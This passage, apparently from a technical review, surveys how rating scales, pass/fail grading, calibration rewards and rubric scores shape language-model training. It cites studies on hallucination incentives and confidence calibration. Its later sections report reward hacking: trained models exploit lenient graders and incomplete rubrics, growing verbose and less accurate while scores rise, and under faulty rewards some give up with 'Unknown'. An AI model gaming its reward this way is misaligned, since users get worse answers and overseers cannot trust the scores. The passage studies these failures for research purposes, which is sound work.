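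| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point | −0.242 |
| Three-point | −0.225 |
| Binary | −0.198 |

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on binary ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). But the difference can't be due to strength of preference, because the experiment used the ordinary DPO loss, which ignores how much higher one response is rated than another.

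A finer scale supplies more comparisons. If there are five answers, one at each grade, the five-point scale orders all ten possible pairs. Merging to three grades creates two ties, which leaves eight ordered pairs. The binary version drops the neutral answer and keeps only the four pairs that compare a toxic answer with a harmless one. It loses the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", so a model can't learn from it how to make a bad answer less bad.

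All the participants used the five-point scale, so the study shows what is lost by merging grades after collecting them. People who see only two buttons might judge differently. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend collecting ratings on each scale separately.

### Four points against ten

A coarser scale did better in an experiment where the rater was a language model. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to check other models' work. It read a question with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and rated its confidence in each. Test cases determined which solution was right for programming questions, and an automatic checker did the same for mathematics. The reward depended on how much higher the model rated the right solution than the wrong one.

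Garg and colleagues tried a scale from 0 to 10 and a four-point scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2. They trained models on programming problems and tested them on programming and mathematics, with 16 attempts at each question. The table shows the average accuracy of the attempts and the share of questions with at least one successful attempt.

| Test | Measure | 0 to 10 | Four-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Average accuracy | 37% | 56% |
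| Programming | At least one success in 16 | 85% | 83% |
| Mathematics | Average accuracy | 50% | 53% |
| Mathematics | At least one success in 16 | 82% | 82% |

The four-point scale raised average accuracy on programming by 19 points. The fall from 85% to 83% is about four questions out of 196. Choosing between two solutions at random would be right half the time, so the model with the finer scale did worse than chance on programming. Ties may explain part of this, since equal ratings don't identify the right solution.

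Garg and colleagues suggest that the finer scale weakened the learning signal by adding many small differences in partial credit. But the coarse scale also has no midpoint, so the model must rate every solution above or below the middle, whereas on the finer scale it can answer 5. Because a model gave all the ratings, the result is only weak evidence about how many grades to offer human annotators, though it is relevant to the growing practice of using language models as judges.

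Partial credit can also reward failure. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, the model rated the wrong program above the right one and received a reward of −1. The group's average was −1.125, so training reinforced the mistake. In one early batch, 18% of all attempts were failures reinforced this way. This can't happen when rewards are only 0 or 1, because a failure scores 0 and the average can't be lower than that.

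Their remedy keeps the bar from falling below the minimum reward for a correct answer, which was zero here. With the four-point scale, the change lowered average accuracy on programming from 67.1% to 65.5% and raised it on mathematics from 60.2% to 61.7%. Both differences are small, and shortening the scale raised accuracy by far more.

### How people use the grades

People may not use every grade on a scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) rated reviewers' questions about scientific papers on whether they took effort, cited evidence and engaged with the paper's content. They began with a scale from 1 to 5, but a quarter of the way through, more than 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s. The final study used yes-or-no ratings.

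That was reasonable for criteria so close to yes-or-no questions. But the middle grades may still have been useful. Up to 15% of the ratings fell between the extremes, and those probably marked borderline cases, for which a target of 0 or 1 is too extreme. The raters were the paper's authors, who had designed the criteria and may have found them clearer than outsiders would.

Ali and colleagues also cite Douven and Schupbach on the opposite habit, central tendency bias, in which people avoid the ends of a scale and favour the middle. They cite a 2010 study by Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert on the number and labelling of response categories as well. It found that a scale's format affects how readily people agree with statements, how often they choose extreme answers and how often they misread items with reversed wording. "Strongly agree" may therefore mean different things on different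 scales, which is a problem for any loss that assigns it a fixed number.

A grade may also mean different things to two people using the same scale. In Ali and colleagues' data, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating to the same kind of answer. For emotional awareness, Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating. These differences could reflect what people noticed in the answers or where they drew the line between grades.

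Ali and colleagues estimated them using ordinal regression, the method behind the learned thresholds, and added a separate adjustment for each participant. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models have no such adjustment, so a harsh annotator's "slightly better" counts the same as a generous one's. Adding one would be a natural next step where each annotator has graded enough pairs. With only five answers per person, as in this study, the estimates would be rough.

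Agreement between raters was modest. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree perfectly. Across all five qualities, people who rated the same answer gave different grades 85% of the time.

The 85% figure overstates the disagreement because it includes cases where one rater chose "agree" and another chose "strongly agree". Merging those grades would make the raters look more consistent without changing anyone's opinion, so higher agreement on a coarse scale is weak evidence that the scale is better. A fairer test is how well a model can learn from the ratings. According to Ali and colleagues, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler found in 2018 that five-point ratings of machine translations trained better reward models than pairwise choices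 did, with similar reliability between raters. But Shah and colleagues' crowdworkers were less accurate when they gave numbers than when they made comparisons, so the result seems to depend on the task.

### Combining several people's grades

When several people rate the same answer, the developer has to decide how to combine their ratings. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, this choice mattered more than the number of points on the scale. Each answer had about three ratings, and the researchers tried five ways of using them, all on the five-point scale.

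| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest grade | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Reducing the scale from five grades to two while keeping every rating worsened the result by 0.044. Keeping all five grades but replacing the individual ratings with a majority vote worsened it by 0.084. Binary ratings from everyone therefore worked better than five-point ratings combined by majority vote (−0.198 against −0.158, where lower is better).

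Majority votes work poorly on fine rating scales. Suppose three people give answer X toxicity ratings of 1, 4 and 5, and three others give answer Y ratings of 1, 2 and 5. Neither answer has a majority grade, so the procedure picks one of each answer's three ratings at random. It ranks X as more toxic in four of the nine possible outcomes and Y in three, and the other two are ties. The averages, 3.33 and 2.67, always rank X as more toxic. Rounding them to the nearest grade, as Ali and colleagues did, makes both 3, which removes the difference. With only two grades and three raters, a vote always has a winner.

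The amount of data explains some of the differences. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many ratings as keeping one per answer, and keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the dataset. But averaging and voting both leave one rating per answer, and averaging still reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than voting did. Finer grades seem to help only if the method of combining them uses their order.

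### Strength without a scale

Even when annotators can only pick one of two answers, the time they take can suggest how strong their preference is. People tend to choose faster when one answer is clearly better, and Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method uses this tendency. It considers only the order of response times within each group of similar comparisons, because long answers take longer to read and some people read slowly.

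If an annotator took 4 seconds to choose between two recipes and 15 to choose between two wedding toasts of similar length, ResponseRank treats the recipe preference as stronger. Training then favours a wider margin for the recipes without specifying how much wider. Learned thresholds similarly use only the order of the grades, but they assume that all annotators share one scale, whereas ResponseRank needs the signal to be consistent only within each group.

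Like choice rates, response times partly reflect how easy a choice was. If an annotator spots a typo in two seconds but needs a minute to work out which of two dosages is safe, the method treats the preference for the answer without the typo as stronger than the preference for the safe dosage. Kaufmann and colleagues needed less data in simulations where response times depended on preference strength, so their results don't show how often real response times mislead in this way.

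### When a finer scale is worth having

According to Liu and colleagues' theory, finer grades help if they average out to the true share of people who prefer answer A. Developers rarely check this, but they could take a few hundred pairs that annotators marked "slightly better" and ask 50 other people to choose the better answer in each. If 90% choose the favoured answer on average, a soft label of 0.75 is too low and should be 0.9. Repeating the check for other grades would show whether higher grades go with wider agreement. If they don't, binary labels are safer.

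The experiments fit this condition fairly well. Five grades helped in the toxicity study, where raters could tell a mildly offensive answer from a vile one and averaging preserved the distinction. They added little for Sharma and colleagues, whose criteria had few intermediate cases. The finer scale clearly did harm in Garg and colleagues' experiment, where the model had to learn to use the scale while learning the task.

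Whitfill and Slocum want labels to record how much better one response is than another, so that training can trade off quality on one prompt against quality on another. None of these experiments tested that use. Even three grades would help with it. The clinic would mark accurate medical advice "significantly better" and the corrected verse "slightly better", and the card publisher would do the reverse. Their datasets, which were identical with binary labels, would then differ, and training could favour a different model for each.

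This works only if annotators grade by importance. If they follow Liu and colleagues' suggestion and grade by how many people would agree, both customers give both pairs the top grade, and the datasets are identical again. A developer therefore has to decide before writing the instructions whether the grades should predict people's choices or guide trade-offs, because the best grades for each purpose are different.

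Even when annotators grade importance, they can't mark a fatal error as worse than any other error that gets the top grade. HelpSteer2's weights make one dangerous piece of medical advice count as much as three typos, and Llama 2's required margins make it count as much as about seven when the margins are large. The clinic's annotators would probably reject both figures, but they can't express that on a scale with three grades.

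## What pass/fail grading does to a model's confidence

For mathematics, code and factual questions, developers often train on pass/fail marks alone. A program checks each answer, and the model gets 1 if it is right and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of naming someone's birthplace correctly scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by saying it isn't sure. Even with a 1% chance, guessing scores higher on average. Wording doesn't affect the mark either, so "definitely Leeds" and "possibly Leeds" score the same.

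### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this incentive to explain why models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. They prove that if every question has a right answer and "I don't know" always scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero.

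"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations begin before grading, when a model learns to predict text. The model will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. According to the paper, later training should remove these errors, but pass/fail grading hinders this.

The argument is mainly about the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose data and training methods that raise these scores, so a model can be pushed to guess even if its own training reward grades answers differently.

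OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. The two models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't prove that binary grading taught o4-mini to guess.

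### A penalty for mistakes at 75% confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The developer picks a confidence threshold, t, above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

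p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only when p is above 0.75. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a mistake creates the same incentive.

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, o4-mini's SimpleQA answers would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would score −56. Both models would have scored higher by never answering, but nobody had told them about a penalty.

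In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025, with and without telling them the scoring rule. They also tested the models with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table compares ordinary accuracy when no scoring rule was stated to the average score when the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

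| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, safeguard | Penalty score, no safeguard | Penalty score, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it every time. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

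Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An abstention also reveals little, because "I don't know" at a threshold of 75% could mean a 74% chance of being right or a 2% chance. A model that states its confidence as a number lets readers choose their own threshold, but training must then reward the model for reporting its confidence honestly.

### Rewarding an honest number

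A scoring rule compares a stated confidence, q, with the result, c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rule is proper if no stated confidence scores better on average than the true chance of being right.

Many natural-looking rules aren't proper. One penalises the distance between the model's stated confidence, q, and the outcome, c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence, its penalty is 0.3 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, an average of 0.42. If it reports 100%, its penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.3, so the rule rewards exaggerated confidence.

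Squaring the distance fixes this. The result is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the true chance is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. In the 70% case, the expected penalty is now 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming 100%. Cross-entropy, also called log loss, is also a proper scoring rule.

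Each pass or fail pulls the model's confidence, q, towards 1 or 0. Over many similar questions, these pulls balance when q equals the true pass rate, p. The formula therefore works even though no single mark reveals p, and the developer doesn't have to soften the marks first, as label smoothing does.

### Why the Brier term doesn't reward giving up

A model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect result by answering every question with nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore keep the point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty from it:

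reward = c − (q − c)²

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Substituting the average penalty from above gives the expected reward:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by setting its stated confidence, q, equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, while one with a 20% chance has at most 0.04. Stating 95% confidence in the first answer would lower its expected reward to −0.33.

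RLCR counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so with a confidence of 0 it earns 0, less than the 0.09 for guessing. RLCR therefore doesn't stop a model from guessing, but it does train the model to report low confidence when the guess is unlikely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules can't replace the Brier score. With log loss, the reward for a stated confidence q is 1 + log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the stated confidence is 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, earns an average of 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19, so a model would earn more by giving the answer that is certain to be wrong. The table shows the expected reward under three rules when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. The last column doubles the weight of the Brier penalty.

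| Chance of being right | With Brier penalty | With log loss | With doubled Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The problem arises when a model is right after stating low confidence. If it states 5% confidence and is right, it earns one point for the answer but loses 3.0 to log loss. If it is wrong, it loses only 0.05. With the single Brier penalty, a right answer always scores 2q more than a wrong one given with the same confidence q, so being right never lowers the score. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule can favour the most likely answer only if the reward for being right is large enough to offset the extra penalty for being right at low confidence. Under log loss, that penalty has no upper limit.

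### What happened to Qwen's confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed. With RLCR, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. The researchers asked the model trained the ordinary way, on 1s and 0s, for its confidence after it had answered.

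The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The third row uses a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, calibration error |
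|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Binary reward lowered Qwen's calibration error on HotpotQA and raised it on the other tasks, because accuracy improved much more on HotpotQA. If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen's average confidence rose from about 93% before training to nearly 100% afterwards, both on HotpotQA and on the other tasks. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points, which narrowed the gap but did not close it, while accuracy on the other tasks hardly changed, so the gap there widened. Even on HotpotQA, the binary-reward model rarely expressed low confidence, and almost all its confidences were between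 0.9 and 1.

The rise in confidence is a side effect, because the binary reward never scored the model's stated confidence. The rise didn't appear in every model. When Damani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B with binary reward, its error on the unfamiliar tasks stayed at 0.48, and Qwen3-8B's went from 0.28 to 0.29. RLCR reduced the error to 0.20 for OLMo and 0.17 for Qwen. There is therefore stronger evidence that binary reward fails to correct overconfidence than that it causes it.

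The RLCR model could have had a calibration error near zero on HotpotQA by stating 62% confidence every time, like the classifier that called every picture a cat with 70% confidence. That would have given it an average Brier penalty of 0.24. Its actual penalty was somewhat better, at 0.21. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, while the binary-reward model did no better than chance, at 50%.

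The RLCR model also had the advantage of writing an analysis before stating its confidence. When the researchers asked the binary-reward model for the same analysis, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

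Rewarding abstention helped much less. Damani and colleagues trained another model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake, which is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' penalty at a threshold of 50%. A model trained this way learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. When they then told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31.

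An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. When the RLCR model tried the same question several times, it also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### Do models really give up?

Damani and colleagues tested the warning about log loss on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. With the Brier penalty, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. With log loss, it gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. But on HotpotQA, log loss lowered accuracy only slightly, to 59.5%, and the model didn't fall back on invalid answers.

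Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same failure on ordinary questions. They calculate that a model gets more reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65% with log loss, or below 50% with a doubled Brier penalty. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing. The table shows its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

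| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero. On another set, and on HotpotQA questions with their paragraphs intact, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, so a test on one dataset can miss a fault that does serious harm on another.

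A developer can still use log loss by giving it less weight and keeping stated confidence away from the extremes. Tan and colleagues tried a weight of about 0.19. At that weight, giving up yields a higher reward than trying only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. Accuracy stayed close to that of training on right answers alone.

### One reward, many thresholds

Tan and colleagues also prove that Kalai and colleagues' penalties and the RLCR reward belong to the same family. If a model were asked the same question at every threshold from 0 to 100%, each with its own penalty for a mistake, stating a confidence of 30% would amount to answering at every threshold below 30% and saying "I don't know" at the rest. A model that overstates its confidence answers at some thresholds where, by its own estimate, answering loses points on average, and one that understates it says "I don't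 know" at some where answering would gain them.

Averaging the scores over all thresholds gives a reward that favours both honesty and the most likely answer, whatever weights the developer puts on the thresholds. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds count most, gives RLCR's reward. Every reward with both properties is an average of this kind, apart from constants that never favour a wrong answer.

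The choice of weights matters when a model can't calibrate itself perfectly. With equal weights, a model loses 3.6 points for a mistake made with 99% confidence, compared with 0.98 in RLCR, so it has more reason to be cautious. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily produced less confident models. But on the mathematics problems where the faulty rewards had failed completely, the equal-weight reward lowered accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%. In theory this reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, so a sound reward doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

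### How the training algorithm can undo a proper score

Even a proper score can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm rescales it. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question, normally subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that dividing by the standard deviation pushes models towards overconfident predictions when outcomes are uncertain.

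Suppose a model forecasts rain on days when the true chance is 80%. For each day it makes a group of attempts, all close to 80%, which are scored against the same weather. Under the Brier score, raising the forecast slightly gains 0.4 points per unit of confidence on a wet day and loses 1.6 on a dry one. Wet days are four times as common, so the two effects cancel and the forecast stays at 80%. But the scores within a group are also four times as spread out on dry days, so dividing by their standard deviation gives each wet or dry day equal weight. Since 80% of days are wet, the forecast then climbs towards 100%. In effect, the division turns the Brier score back into the improper rule that penalises the plain distance between forecast and outcome.

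Leaving out the division solves the problem, and Damani and colleagues did so in their experiments. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, does the same and notes that when there are several possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

### Several answers with a confidence for each

Binary reward also narrows the range of answers a model gives. If a patient's symptoms suggest a 40% chance of tuberculosis and a 30% chance each of pneumonia and bronchitis, a model that always answers "tuberculosis" is right 40% of the time. A model that gives the three answers in proportion to their probabilities is right 34% of the time. Training on 1s and 0s therefore favours the first model, and readers can no longer tell from its answers that the other two illnesses were nearly as likely. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026)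 expects such training to cause overconfidence for this reason. It notes that when the options form a fixed list and the right one is known, developers can skip reinforcement learning and fit the probabilities directly with a proper scoring rule.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extend RLCR to open questions, which have no fixed list of answers. The model learns to write three different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 short case descriptions, each with a set of diagnoses plausible given the symptoms. For comparison, they took a model trained to give one answer and ran it three times on each case.

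| Measure | One answer, run three times | Three answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses per case | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 55% | 43% |
| Calibration error of a single answer | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tokens per case | 1,378 | 510 |

When the model wrote three answers at once, it found more of the plausible diagnoses using far less text, but its first answer was less often right. A clinic might accept that if it wants a list of conditions to rule out, but not if it reads only the first answer.

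On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the three-answer model was much worse calibrated than the one-answer model, with a calibration error of 0.31 on its leading answer, compared with 0.13. Its three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A proper scoring rule should have corrected this, but the model didn't produce lower totals often enough to learn that they scored higher.

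### What the marks can't show

All these methods use the same pass/fail marks as ordinary binary training. If a model passes 30 of 100 similar questions, those marks are evidence that its confidence on such questions should be 30%, and a reward that scores its stated confidence lets it learn this. The researchers who blame the loss function are right in this case, because the uncertainty could be recovered from the marks.

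However, the model's confidence is only an estimate of whether its answer will pass. HotpotQA's grader accepts only answers that match the answer key word for word, so a calibrated model's confidence must be lower when a correct answer might fail because of its wording. Tan and colleagues warn that such grading errors can distort the confidence a model learns.

A pass/fail mark also can't show how bad a failure was. If a patient asks about a dose and the key says 50 mg, then 55 mg and 500 mg both score 0. A model that is 70% sure of its answer can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show whether the other 30% consists of small errors or overdoses. Developers can set a higher confidence threshold for medical questions than for trivia, which adds information about the stakes that the marks don't contain. But every wrong answer to a given question still gets the same penalty,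 so a model that has to choose between two doses will choose the one more likely to match the key, even if that dose would be far more dangerous if wrong.

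## What happens when pass/fail criteria are added into one score

A list of criteria, unlike a single pass/fail mark, can separate a dose of 55 mg from one of 500 mg. If one criterion is that the dose matches the answer key and another is that it stays below the safe maximum, 55 mg meets one criterion and 500 mg meets neither. Developers use such lists, called rubrics, mostly for open-ended questions without an answer key.

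Each criterion has a weight. A grader, usually a language model, marks it 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) gives an example from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. A user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on easing the strain and improving posture, earns 6 for advice to text less and call more, and loses 5 for failing to say which symptoms need a professional. The usual formula divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, so if these were the whole rubric, an answer with only the posture instructions would score (9 − 5) / 15, or 0.27. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud,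 Rezaei et al., 2026) counts avoiding a fault as points earned, so the same answer would score 9/20, or 0.45.

### Why developers like rubrics

A pass/fail question such as "Does the answer say when to see a doctor?" is clearer than "How good is this answer?", and a developer can see exactly which criteria an answer failed. Adding up the marks produces a graded score, which gives partial credit to answers that meet only some of the criteria. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues for keeping this partial credit, because GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, works only if answers of different quality get different rewards.

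Graders should also agree more often on narrow questions, but the evidence for this is indirect. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass/fail marks per field. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally, within the range earlier benchmarks report for agreement between human experts. On HealthBench, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports 0.65 for the average physician on a similar measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. These results suggest that models can mark criteria about as consistently as experts do. Neither comparison included overall ratings, so they don't show whether experts agree more when they mark separate criteria.

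### Five small points for one large one

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever. The rubric has one critical criterion, that the answer tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today, with a weight of 5. It also has five minor criteria, each with a weight of 1, about fluids, clothing, room temperature, rest and how to use a thermometer. Answer A gives all the minor advice but never mentions a doctor. Answer B says only to see a doctor today. Both score 5/10, or 0.5.

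Nobody compared A with B and judged them equally good. Whoever set the weights judged how important each criterion was, but adding the marks also implies that meeting five minor criteria makes up for missing the critical one. The total also hides which criteria an answer met, since the 64 possible patterns of marks produce only 11 different scores. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of marks. The model also estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, but it still assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality.

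Raising the critical weight to 15 would put B ahead, by 0.75 to 0.25, but training favours whatever raises the average score most easily. Suppose a model currently gives the critical advice 30% of the time and each piece of minor advice 50% of the time. Giving the critical advice 40% of the time would add 0.1 × 15/20, or 0.075, to the average reward. Giving every piece of minor advice 100% of the time would add 0.5 × 5/20, or 0.125. If the minor advice is easy to add and the critical advice takes clinical judgment, training will favour the minor advice even at the higher weight.

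Other ways of combining the marks avoid the tie but introduce trade-offs of their own.

| Answer | Sum | All six must hold | Missing the critical one cancels all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all but the critical one | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: only the critical one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All but one minor one | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| All six | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all six criteria must hold, an answer that leaves out the thermometer gets the same failing score as one that leaves out the doctor. The veto in the last column ranks the answers sensibly here, but someone has to identify the critical criterion first, and a single marking error can then erase the whole score. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a veto for faults. When its grader, a language model, confirms a fault, the answer loses its credit for the other criteria. A developer can also have the grader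 read the whole list and give one overall score, in which case the grader decides how to weigh the criteria against each other.

### When the grader gives credit by mistake

A rubric score can go up without the answers getting better if the grader marks criteria wrongly or if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two causes in a study released in May 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science prompts from the RubricHub dataset. Language models wrote the dataset's criteria and weights and also did all the marking. The training grader was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked its marks.

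Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, read in claims that the answers never made, or gave credit just for being on the right topic.

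*MetaRubric* (2026) found that graders sometimes gave credit for a criterion when the required content was entirely missing. In that study, too, the training reward rose while a stricter panel's scores fell.

A better grader helps. On HealthBench, which none of these models had trained on, the original model scored 0.214. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader raised the score to 0.293 by step 200, but it then fell to 0.277. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader raised the score from 0.214 to 0.316 by the end.

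### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader against the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel of three strong models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. Poor grading is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the same panel judged both times.

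In ratings made without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers also became almost three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for things it should avoid. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer can be wrong or long-winded. The trained model met more of the criteria for what to include (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for what to avoid (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

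The 78.4% partly reflects the judges' instructions. When they worked without the rubric, they were told to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against the style that the rubric encouraged.

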